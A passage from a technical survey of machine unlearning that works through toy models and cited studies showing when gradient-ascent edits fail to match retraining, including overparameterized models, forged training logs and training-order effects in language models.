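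Retraining raises the weight because training averages over the examples that remain. Forgetting removes a tenth of the whole dataset but only 5 of the 105 examples with this feature, so the feature makes up a larger share of what is left. Ascent lowers the weight because, of the examples with this feature, it uses only the 5 forgotten ones.

Outside the range, descent-ascent starts in the right direction. If only one forgotten example has the feature, the descent-ascent solution lies between the original and the reference. If 12 or more do, retraining lowers the weight slightly, but the descent-ascent objective has no minimum, so the weight falls without limit. The weight passes the reference as it falls, so stopping at the right moment could work for that feature.

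Because the shares have to balance across features, if $\alpha$ is below $|F|/|R|$ for one feature, it must be above $|F|/|R|$ for another. A move away from the reference on one weight therefore comes with a move towards the reference, and usually past it, on another. If the whole forget set has the same feature, $\alpha$ is at or above the upper limit, and the original weight can't lie strictly between the other two.

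The clearest failure comes when the forget set takes the same share of every feature, as a large random one roughly would. Then $\alpha = |F|/|R|$ throughout, and retraining changes nothing because every average stays the same. The unedited model is therefore exactly right, but descent-ascent sets all its weights to zero.

These results depend on how training weighs the data against the penalty. If training summed losses instead of averaging them, removing examples could only lower a weight, and the reference would always lie between the original and the descent-ascent solution, when that solution exists. Averages with a fixed penalty are common in practice, so the assumption is reasonable, but correlation doesn't in general make the edit move in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse two partly overlapping features and find numerically that a harmful range exists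 there too. They acknowledge that their models are simple and that more complex models or methods might avoid the problem.

### A minimum that fine-tuning can't leave

Training on the retain set after gradient ascent repairs the damage if the loss is convex and the training lasts long enough, since there is only one minimum to find. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a small nonconvex example where such training fails to repair it.

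The model classifies a number $x$ by passing $ax + bx^2$ through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The data consist of five negative examples at $-1$, four positive ones at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4. A quadratic can cross a threshold at most twice, and these labels change three times, so the model can't fit all four positions. The best solution misclassifies only the example at 3 and gets the other 13 right.

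Now suppose the model must forget two of the four positives at 4. A retrained model still gets only the example at 3 wrong, so it classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. In descent-ascent, the loss terms for the two forgotten examples cancel those for the two retained ones at 4, so the loss no longer depends on the model's prediction there. The solution that minimizes this loss fits the other three positions and gets both retained examples at 4 wrong. It is also a local minimum of the retain-set loss, so gradient descent on the retain set leaves the model there.

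If both learning rates are the same, exact cancellation requires equal numbers of retained and forgotten copies at that position. A different ratio of learning rates would require a different ratio of copies.

### A feature the original model never learned

In the examples so far, the original model already had everything the reference needed. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset where this isn't true, even though the forget set can be an arbitrarily small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data.

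Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or $-1$ and two kinds of input. One is a shortcut, a single number that reveals the label. The other is a pair of numbers with random signs $z_1$ and $z_2$. In the retain set, the label is 1 if the signs match and $-1$ if they differ. This is a version of XOR ("exclusive or"), a pattern in which neither number alone predicts the label. The forget set reverses this rule.

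| | Share of data | Label $y$ | Shortcut $s$ | Pair $\tilde z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $1-\varepsilon$ | $z_1 z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ |
| Forget set | $\varepsilon$ | $-z_1 z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ |

The sizes of the pairs make the two rules cancel. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the product of the two numbers is 0.01 or $-0.01$ in each of 99 retained examples and 0.99 or $-0.99$ in the one forgotten example, so the retained examples together have the same strength as the forgotten one, in the opposite direction.

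The network's output is

$$f(s, \tilde z) = as + \tfrac12 (u \cdot \tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12 (v \cdot \tilde z)^2$$

The model uses the shortcut through the weight $a$, and the difference between the two squares can represent XOR. Training starts with $a = 0$ and $u = v = (\delta, 0)$, so the squares cancel. It uses the logistic loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps.

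On the full dataset, the two rules contribute equal and opposite gradients to $u$ and $v$, which therefore never move. Only $a$ grows, and the network relies entirely on the shortcut. Without the forget set nothing cancels the retained rule, and both parts of the network grow. Dolgova and colleagues show that their contributions to the margin on retained examples are

$$\text{shortcut: } \frac{c^2}{\varepsilon}\,G \qquad\qquad \text{XOR: } \varepsilon\delta^2 \sinh(2G)$$

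where $G$ increases without limit during training. The shortcut's contribution grows in proportion to $G$ and the XOR contribution grows exponentially, because larger values of $u$ and $v$ produce larger gradients for each other. However small $\varepsilon$ is, XOR eventually dominates.

Theorem 4.1 states this in terms of feature strength, the variance of a feature's activity across the data. In the original model, the XOR feature's strength is exactly zero throughout training. In the retrained reference, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the XOR feature's strength tends to zero. An edit that only removes or weakens what the original model learned can't produce a model like the retrained one.

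The change of features described by the theorem can take a very long time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the formulas imply that retraining would need more than $10^{26}$ steps at a learning rate of 1 before the XOR feature became as strong as the shortcut. This is because logistic gradients shrink exponentially as the margin grows, and the shortcut has already made the margin large. With a weaker shortcut, $c = 0.1$, about 50 steps are enough. So the change is realistic when the shortcut is weak, but no actual training run would approach the theorem's limit when the shortcut is strong.

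The exact zero also depends on exact cancellation. With a slight imbalance the original model would learn a little of the XOR feature.

### How long ascent takes

Dolgova and colleagues compare several edits on this network. One trains it on the forget set with random labels, which pushes the output on forgotten examples towards zero, the best prediction when labels are random. The output reaches zero only if the shortcut and XOR contributions cancel on those examples, which fixes the relative strength of the two features. Theorem 4.2 shows that the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is 49.5 for a forget set of 1%. Adding training on the retain set doesn't change this limit.

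Once XOR dominates, the reference model applies the retained rule to the forgotten examples and gets every one wrong with high confidence, rather than scoring at chance. The right forget-set accuracy is therefore zero here, whereas for a random forget set it was about the same as test accuracy. No fixed target for the forget-set score would be right in both cases.

Gradient ascent does better. The forgotten labels follow the reversed rule, so raising their loss teaches the network the retained rule and weakens the shortcut. Theorem 4.3 concerns how long this takes. Train the original and the reference for the same time $T$, then run ascent from the original until its ratio of shortcut to XOR strength matches the reference's. As $T$ grows, the time ascent needs, as a share of $T$, tends to

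$$\int_0^\infty \exp\!\left(-z - (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2 \sinh\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)z}{c^2}\right) dz$$

This is always below 1, but it approaches 1 if the initial weights $\delta$ are very small or the shortcut strength $c$ is very large.

Ascent spends most of this time undoing the shortcut. By the end of a long training run, the margin is large and the gradient has almost vanished. Ascent starts with that tiny gradient and lowers $a$ back along the path training took, at nearly the same speed. If the XOR feature stayed negligible, the return would take as long as the original training. As the XOR feature grows, it reduces the margin on the forgotten examples and speeds up the return.

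With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the integral is about 0.91 for $c = 1$ but less than 0.03 for $c = 0.1$. Ascent is therefore slow in the setting where retraining takes impossibly long to develop the new feature. It takes only a small share of the training time when retraining develops the feature quickly.

A share of training time isn't the same share of the computation, either. If each step processes its whole dataset, as in the theorem, an ascent step with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes a ninth as much computation as a retraining step, so 91% of the training time takes about 10% of the computation. That saving disappears if both procedures use batches of the same size. A higher learning rate could also shorten the early phase, when the gradients are tiny.

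Matching the ratio of two strengths doesn't make the models the same. If ascent continues past the matching point, $a$ falls below zero, so the shortcut counts towards the wrong label, whereas in the reference $a$ keeps growing. Stopping at the right time requires knowing the reference's ratio. The theorem also leaves out descent on the retain set, which practical methods usually add.

The construction favours ascent in one respect, since the forgotten examples contain the exact reverse of the retained rule, and ascent can learn the new feature only because of this. If retraining instead developed a feature unrelated to the forgotten examples, their gradients would carry no information about it, and a local edit could not find it.

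## Proofs of failure in overparameterized models

A model is overparameterized if it has enough free weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Large neural networks usually are. In such a model, the gradient on the forget set can be exactly zero when training ends, so gradient ascent doesn't change the weights. The retain set also doesn't determine what retraining would produce.

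### Two examples and two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and its loss is half the squared error. The retain set has one example, with input (1, 0) and $y = 1$. The forget set also has one, with input (1, 1) and $y = 3$. Training starts with both weights at zero.

Only the weights (1, 2) fit both examples, so training on the full dataset ends there. During retraining, the gradient is always a multiple of the retained input, (1, 0), so the second weight stays at zero and training ends at the weights (1, 0). For the forgotten input, the original model predicts 3 and the retrained model predicts 1.

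At (1, 2) the model makes no error on either example, so both gradients are zero and an ascent step of any size leaves the weights unchanged. The Newton step also fails, because the loss on the retained example has no curvature along the second weight, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set does not change a model that interpolates its training data, meaning that it fits every example exactly, if an exact fit minimizes the loss. Any change comes from random noise that the method adds. The same is true if the update rescales the gradients with an inverse Hessian, as influence functions do.

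Real training usually stops just short of an exact fit, leaving a tiny gradient that ascent amplifies. Suppose training stops when the model predicts 2.99 for the forgotten input, an error of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies that error by 1.2, and after 29 steps the prediction has fallen to about 1, the same as the retrained model's. But both weights have also fallen by about 1, so the model predicts roughly 0 for the retained input instead of 1. The direction of the edit depends on the sign of the leftover error. If training had stopped at a prediction of 3.01, ascent would have raised both weights and reached the same forget-set loss near (2, 3).

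### What weight decay preserves

Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights that prevents an exact fit. In the example, with a penalty of $0.005\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, full training ends at (1.010, 1.971) and retraining ends at (0.990, 0). The forget-set gradient is −0.0197 on each weight. The retained loss, including the penalty, has curvature 1.01 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. The Newton step is now (−0.0195, −1.971), which reaches the retrained weights exactly.

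*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) uses the same step to calculate how retraining changes any prediction in linear regression with weight decay. As the penalty in the example shrinks towards zero, the gradient and the curvature along the second weight both shrink, but their ratio stays close to −2. So the gradient still contains the information an edit needs, but plain ascent can't extract it. A learning rate of 100 would move the second weight by the right amount but also lower the first weight by 1.97.

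Descent-ascent minimizes the retained loss plus the weight-decay penalty, minus $\rho$ times the forget-set loss. By Zhao and colleagues' condition, this objective has a minimum in the example only if $\rho$ is below about 0.0099. At $\rho = 0.005$, the second weight at the minimum is −2.03, about as far below the retrained value as the original was above it. Without weight decay, no positive $\rho$ gives a minimum.

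### The starting point decides

Without weight decay, every setting with $w_1 = 1$ fits the retained example perfectly, including the original model's (1, 2). We therefore can't define the counterfactual as "any model that minimizes the loss on the retain set", because a company could meet that definition by returning the original model unchanged. The ambiguity also matters in neural networks. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) reports that models in the same low-loss region can differ substantially on measures of privacy.

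Gradient descent settles on one of these solutions because it never moves the weights in a direction that no training gradient covers. In those directions the starting values remain:

| Starting weights | After training on both examples | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 5) | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |

The dataset and the finished weights are the same in every row, but the retrained models differ. If training started at (0, 2), the best edit is to do nothing. Knowing the number of training examples was enough to find the right answer in the one-weight averaging model, but here even someone with the finished weights and every training example would also need to know where training started. A reference that continues training from the original weights, such as the one Zhao and colleagues use for their image classifiers, would stay at (1,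 2) in all three cases.

The starting weights of a fine-tuned model like those in TOFU are publicly available because they come from a published model. If a model was trained from random weights, its starting weights can be recovered only if someone kept them or the seed. Even when the starting weights are known, the order of training stages can change which solution training reaches, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows for linear regression.

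With the logistic loss, the starting point matters less in principle, because the limiting direction that Melamed and colleagues rely on is the same from every start for a linear classifier. But the weights approach that direction so slowly that a realistic training run would still reflect its starting weights. If the retained example above were a classification example with a positive label and training started at (0, 2), the first weight would need about 500 million steps at a learning rate of 1 to become ten times as large as the second.

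### The simplest model that fits

Block and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing a target. Among all models that minimize the retain-set loss, theirs is the one with the lowest complexity $R$:

$$\theta_R \in \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_R(\theta')$$

Here $R(\theta)$ could be the length of the weight vector or the number of neurons in use. Solving this directly would amount to retraining, so they start from the original weights $\theta$ and look for a change $\Delta$ that makes the model simpler without disturbing its predictions on retained examples. To first order, a prediction $f(\theta, x_i)$ stays the same if the change is orthogonal to its gradient. They therefore solve

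$$\min_\Delta\ R(\theta + \Delta) + \hat R(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla f(\theta, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \ \text{ for every } x_i \in R$$

where the $R$ in the constraint is the retain set and $\hat R$ is an extra penalty that keeps the change small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. The constraint uses gradients of the model's output, not of its loss. The gradient of the loss is the output gradient multiplied by the error, so it vanishes when the error does, but the output gradient remains.

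In the two-weight example, the output gradient for the retained input is (1, 0), so only the second weight is free to change. Minimizing the weight vector's length sets that weight to zero and gives the weights (1, 0), the same result as retraining from zero. This calculation doesn't use the forgotten example, whereas a gradient-ascent edit uses only that example.

What Block and colleagues can guarantee depends on the type of model:

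| Model | Measure of complexity | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Length of the weight vector | Finds the simplest model exactly |
| Linear network with several layers | Length of the combined linear predictor | Exact if only the first layer may change |
| Linear network with several layers | Length of all the weights together | Exact after rebuilding the layers from the previous solution |
| Two-layer nonlinear network | Number of active neurons | Fits the retain set with at most one active neuron per retained example |

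The last guarantee is much weaker than the others. It limits the number of neurons but doesn't ensure that the result is the smallest possible network, which nobody knows how to calculate in general. If the original network has 500 neurons and the retain set has 1,000 examples, it already meets the limit. The method changes only the output layer and then deletes neurons that the output no longer uses. The surviving neurons keep the input weights they learned from the full dataset, so Block and colleagues' conclusion that no trace of the forget set remains seems too strong.

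For linear regression trained from zero, retraining produces the simplest model that fits the retained data perfectly. Every gradient is a combination of the retained inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, and the only perfect fit in that space has the smallest norm of any perfect fit. From any other starting point, gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to the start. An edit can reproduce this by using the distance from the starting weights as $R$. For a fine-tuned model, that is the distance from the weights before fine-tuning.

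The answer changes when the model is not linear in its weights. Suppose a model predicts $u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$ and the retain set is one example with input (1, 2) and $y = 2$. The shortest linear predictor that fits this example has coefficients (0.4, 0.8), while the shortest weight vector $u$ that fits it gives coefficients (0, 1). Gradient descent with very small steps ends near (0.01, 0.995) if both coefficients start at 0.0001, and near (0.78, 0.61) if both start at 1. So the shortest $u$ closely predicts the result of retraining from the tiny start, but neither solution closely predicts the result from the larger one. Minimizing the number of neurons resembles ordinary training even less, because nothing in ordinary training turns neurons off just because fewer could fit the data.

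Block and colleagues give a sensible definition of a model free of the forget set's influence, but it only describes the model that training without the forget set would produce if training is biased toward the same kind of simplicity. They leave deep networks to future work.

Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, alternates between ordinary descent on the retain set and shrinking the weights in directions orthogonal to a sample of retained gradients. In one test, they trained a small network on points from a sine curve together with forget-set points that all had $y = 1.5$, then measured the largest gap between the edited network and the sine curve. After 1,000 passes, the median gap was 0.84 for MinNorm-OG, 1.58 for descent on the retain set and 1,700 for gradient ascent. Ascent clearly diverges, but 0.84 is still a large gap for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1. A retrained network might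 not follow the curve exactly between its training points either, so the gap doesn't directly measure how far the edited network is from a retrained one.

In another test, the network had to switch to a different feature. The images showed the digits 0 and 1 in two colours. Colour predicted the digit in the retain set, but the forget set had the colours swapped, so the original network had to rely on shape. A network trained only on the retain set would use colour, which is easier to learn. Using 1% of the retain set, MinNorm-OG made the network classify images by colour with 100% median accuracy after five passes. Plain ascent stayed at 50%, which is chance. Descent-ascent reached 90% after five passes and 100% after eight, so adding the retain set made the ascent method work here.

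### Forged training histories

In the table of starting points, the same finished weights lead to several retrained models. The first section described the converse, in which different datasets lead to the same weights. Here, training from zero on a single example with input (1, 2) and $y = 5$ also produces the weights (1, 2).

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi and colleagues use this to cheat an auditor, a method they call forging. A company keeps a log of the weights and the batch of data at every training step. When someone asks it to delete an example, it replaces each logged batch containing that example with another batch that produces nearly the same update, and leaves the logged weights unchanged. An auditor who recomputes the steps finds only small errors, so the company can claim that its unchanged model never used the example.

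Large batches make this easier because their average gradients are close to the overall mean. If single-example updates have total variance $\sigma^2$, the chance that the average over a batch of $b$ examples differs from the mean by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(b\epsilon^2)$. Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They sampled random batches of 1,000 images, kept the best match, and reproduced single updates with an error of about $10^{-6}$.

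Whether that is small enough depends on the size of the errors in honest recomputation. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these at around $10^{-8}$ for a similar digit classifier on the same hardware. At standard precision, forged batches with every example replaced had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones. Replacing only one example in a batch gave errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the largest honest ones, depending on the example and the stage of training. An auditor who knows the normal level of error would therefore catch the existing attacks. Baluta and colleagues had argued for accepting no error at all, but Suliman and colleagues point out that the auditor may not have the original hardware. Honest training on another type of graphics processor produced errors of up to $10^{-6}$.

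Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact forgeries. In a fully connected network, two different single examples with ordinary class labels can never have the same gradient. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact matches, but these may need impossible pixel values, and nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the set of data points whose gradient matches a target to within $\epsilon$ has a volume that shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 20, a tolerance one tenth as large reduces this bound by a factor of ten billion. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor could detect.

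These replies make a complete training log better evidence of what a model was trained on. They don't help someone who has only the finished weights, because training on a different dataset can produce the same weights without copying any step of the original run. A forged log also doesn't show what retraining would do, because the forger chose the batches to match the original updates.

### Why wide networks score better

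In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) trained image classifiers of up to 21 different widths and applied five unlearning methods, including descent-ascent, tuning each method separately for each width. Overparameterized networks, meaning those wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training data, usually gave the best combination of successful unlearning and low test error, contrary to what the results above might suggest.

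They measured success in two ways. For privacy, they tested whether an attacker who sees only the loss on an image can tell forgotten images from test images of the same classes. Ideally, the attacker is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For removing bias, they measured the share of forgotten images that the edited network misclassifies, and counted a higher share as better.

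Neither score measures distance from a retrained network, and the second can reward moving away from it. In one experiment, the forget set had 1,000 images from 20 classes, about 50 of the 500 training images in each class. A network retrained on the remaining images would still recognize many of the forgotten ones, but a perfect second score requires getting all of them wrong. The privacy score is closer to the counterfactual because a retrained network would respond to the forgotten images much as it does to test images, though many other networks would too.

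Alon and Dar explain the advantage by looking at where predictions changed. They sampled points on planes passing through training images and compared each network's predictions before and after unlearning. Wide networks could change their predictions near the forgotten images while keeping most others the same. One method that never uses the forget set failed to remove bias from wide networks, which fits this explanation. For the privacy goal, they compared how much predictions changed near and far from the forgotten images with how much they changed in retrained networks. But two networks can change their predictions equally often and still change them to different answers.

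An edit can also set the two-weight model's prediction for the forgotten input to any value by changing the second weight, which has no effect on the retained example. This makes almost any score on the forget set easy to reach, but only one value of the weight matches retraining, and the score doesn't show which one.

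## Path dependence: the same data learned in a different order

The two-weight model in the last section learned both of its examples at once. Language models usually learn in stages, for example general text first, then instructions, then refusals of dangerous requests. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one left, so the finished model depends on the order of the stages as well as the data. Researchers call this path dependence. A gradient-ascent edit uses the finished weights and the forget set, with no record of that order.

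### Two examples in two orders

Let A be the retained example from that model, with input (1, 0) and $y = 1$, and let B be the forgotten one, with input (1, 1) and $y = 3$. Training now starts with the weights at zero and fits the examples one at a time, each time moving to the nearest weights that fit the current example exactly.

| Order | After the first stage | Finished weights | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
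|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| B, then A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2.5 |

Without B, only A's stage remains, so retraining gives (1, 0) in both cases.

Ascent on B doesn't reach the reference's weights, (1, 0), from either model. The first model fits B exactly, so its gradient is zero and it stays at (2, 1). The second model predicts 2.5 for B, and ascent lowers both of its weights equally. Its second weight therefore stays 0.5 above its first, whereas the reference's is 1 below. When its prediction for B has fallen to 1, matching the reference, its weights are (0.25, 0.75) and it predicts 0.25 for A instead of 1.

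The first model is close to a case where ascent works. Training on B raised both weights by 1, and ascent on B lowers them equally, so ascent would move along a line that contains the reference. If training had stopped slightly early, as in the last section's example, ascent would pass very close to (1, 0), but it would still have to stop at the right moment.

### Why the gap between two histories grows

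In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Each training stage fits its own dataset while a penalty of strength $\mu$ keeps the weights near their previous values $\theta_{\text{prev}}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs. The toy case is the limit as $\mu$ goes to zero. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, then undergo gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ on the same $k$ forgotten examples, whose inputs are $X_F$.

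Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ ascent steps. Both models ascend on the same examples, so the target values cancel when we subtract one update from the other:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_F^\top X_F\Big)\,\Delta_t$$

The part of the gap that lies in directions covered by the forgotten inputs grows at every step, while the rest stays the same. In the toy case, the two models' predictions for B start 0.5 apart. Each step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies this difference by 1.2, so it reaches 3.1 after 10 steps and 19 after 20.

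Theorem 3.1 turns this into a bound on predictions. If $d_t$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a large enough set of test inputs, then after some number of steps

$$d_t \ge C\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $C$ and $\rho$ are positive and don't depend on $t$. The proof shows that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, the initial gap almost surely has some component in the forgotten directions. An exception is a pair of stages whose inputs are exactly orthogonal, because then the order makes no difference. If both edited models were within $\epsilon$ of the same reference by this measure, they would be within $4\epsilon$ of each other. So once $d_t$ exceeds $4\epsilon$, at least one of them has missed.

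The exponential growth is less informative than it sounds. The update formula multiplies any gap between models, including one caused by a different random seed or by rounding. Gradient ascent on a squared error also eventually moves a single model away from any fixed reference, so a long run fails even with only one training history. The theorem also compares the models after the same number of steps, but an edit could stop each one after a different number.

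The constant part of the gap supports a stronger objection. In linear regression, an edit built from forget-set gradients can change the weights only in directions spanned by the forgotten inputs. If two models differ in a direction outside this span, they still differ in it no matter when each edit stops, so they can't both reach the same weights. This is true even if ascent doesn't diverge.

Both arguments assume that the two histories share a reference, but the theorem lets the forget set be any examples, perhaps a few from each stage. Retraining would then keep two stages in each history's original order, so each history would have its own reference and the edited models ought to differ. Exponential growth would still push the edited models further apart than the two references are, but it would take longer to prove a failure.

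### Moving the forget set through a training pipeline

Yu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in five language models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages. Three stages always came in the same order: following instructions, the TOFU questions about invented authors, and school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset. The remaining stage taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, with answers that began "Sorry, I cannot assist you". They placed this stage first, second, third or last, which gave four training histories for each model.

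The forget set was the 4,500 refusals. The researchers edited every model with three local methods, for one pass through the set, or about 35 updates. The first method was plain gradient ascent. The second, negative preference optimization (NPO), begins with the same step but slows down on an answer as its probability falls below what the original model gave it. The third, SimNPO, is similar but slows down according to the answer's probability alone.

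Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it. For gradient ascent the scores were:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

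With natural logarithms, a score of 7.89 means a typical refusal became about 2,700 times less likely, and a score of 0.18 means it became about 1.2 times less likely. The edit used half the learning rate for the 13B and 14B models, which may explain some of their low scores. The negative score means refusals became more likely on average. Perhaps the exact wording lost probability while its rewordings gained some.

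The effect on mathematics also depended on where the refusals came in the training order. With plain ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 12 percentage points in Llama3.1-8B, 24 in Llama2-13B and 57 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No position was consistently the best, since putting the refusals last produced the most favourable change in Llama2-13B but the least favourable in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

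### Slow forgetting of what was learned last

The most regular pattern in the forget scores is that refusals learned last are the hardest to remove. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. The last position has the lowest forget score in 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three methods. Both exceptions use SimNPO. Yu and colleagues mention the one with Qwen2.5-1.5B but not the one with Qwen2.5-14B. The first three positions follow no clear order, so forgetting doesn't consistently get easier the longer ago the model learned something.

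The toy case suggests a reason. The model that learned B last fits B almost perfectly, so ascent starts with almost no gradient. With an initial error of 0.01, ascent needs 29 steps to bring the model's prediction down to 1. The model that went on to learn A has an error of 0.5 on B and needs about 8 steps. In the experiment, the learning rate fell towards the end of each stage, which lets a model fit that stage's data closely. Training on later stages then disturbed the fit to earlier data, so only the last stage's fit was left intact. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which unlearning starts near a local optimum and fails if the updates stay confined there.

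A close fit can't fully explain path dependence. In the two smaller Llama models, some pairs of histories gave nearly the same initial probabilities for both the refusals and the retained answers, yet the models diverged during the edit. Yu and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The recency effect appeared with two learning-rate schedules. With NPO, it held at every learning rate tested for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only at the higher rates for the small Llama model.

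Models that forgot more slowly often lost less of their other abilities. But at a high learning rate, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had learned the refusals last forgot them slowest and also suffered the most damage to its other abilities.

The recency effect is awkward for gradient ascent because the most recent data should be the easiest to remove. Little later training has built on it, and in the toy case it is the only data whose removal lies along the ascent line. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, shows that having a record of training can change the result. In convex models that learn from a stream of examples, replaying a short window of recent training without the deleted examples exactly recovered the counterfactual model when those examples were recent. For deletions chosen at random, the same window did no better than leaving the model alone.

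### Whether the edited models missed the reference

Yu and colleagues did not compare any edited model with a retrained one. They argue that the comparison is unnecessary because models that behave differently can't all match the same reference.

The design supports the premise that all four histories share one reference. Removing the refusals leaves instructions, TOFU and mathematics in the same order in each history. The optimizer and learning-rate schedule restart at each stage, so dropping a stage doesn't alter how the others run. The run with the refusals last reaches this reference just before its final stage, so a copy saved then would have allowed a direct comparison without further training.

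The GSM8K figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure changes from each model's own starting accuracy. Suppose the reference would score 50%. A model that starts at 40% should gain 10 points and one that starts at 60% should lose 10, so their changes should differ by 20 points. The forget scores have the same problem.

Pairs with nearly the same starting behaviour avoid this problem. If two such models are moving toward the same reference, they should change by about the same amount, but in the experiment they didn't. At least one must have missed the reference by at least half the final difference between the two. This is sound evidence against applying one fixed recipe to every history, but it doesn't show how far the other models missed, or whether a model with one of the histories came close.

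A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B gives clearer evidence. The training data had 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. Yu and colleagues trained a model on the three sets of responses in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. That wording became unlikely in all six models. The other compliant wording also became unlikely in the two models that had learned the removed wording first, but not in the other four.

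Removing that wording from the six orders leaves two references, one that learned the refusals before the other compliant wording and one that learned them after. Three of the orders lead to each reference, and in both groups one edited model disagreed with the other two. The researchers call the broader loss "deep forgetting" and generally consider it desirable, because safety training is meant to stop every version of a harmful answer. By the counterfactual standard, the broader loss is probably the mistake, since a model retrained without one wording would still have learned the other.

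### How sharply the reference is defined

Some of the divergence could also be retraining noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds, but only for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few updates and then widened steadily, as the update formula predicts for any initial gap. Differences between histories are therefore more convincing early in the edit than later.

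The reference is also noisy, because it too comes from a training run. Kwok and colleagues showed that changing one weight early in training can redirect a network, but they found that this sensitivity had dropped sharply after 0.5% of training. The distance between their copies didn't grow exponentially as training continued, unlike the gap between two models under ascent. More pretraining didn't always make fine-tuning steadier. On two of five language tasks, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining was the most easily diverted.

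Loss is a poor guide to how far such copies have separated. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that 200 steps after a weight perturbation of $10^{-5}$ at a sensitive checkpoint, the validation loss had barely changed, but 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers were different. This sensitivity was concentrated in particular periods of training.

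Larger models may have a better-defined reference. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. During training, the models grew more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest ones never did. Probabilities converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. This matters for unlearning because questions about a forget set usually concern names and facts.

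Changing the order of training is a more systematic disturbance than changing the seed. For one small step on each of two datasets, the expansion in the first section gives its size:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

Here $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of each dataset's loss at the starting weights. With plain gradient descent, the effect of order is thus proportional to the square of the learning rate. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the effect is proportional to the learning rate itself when the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, as AdamW does. Yu and colleagues used AdamW in their main experiment.

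The order of training stages can have almost no effect on ordinary scores. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question answering and summarization in both orders, and also by alternating between the two tasks. The scores stayed within 0.2 points of each other. Each stage trained its own adapter blocks, which are small sets of added weights, so a later stage couldn't overwrite the weights an earlier one had trained.

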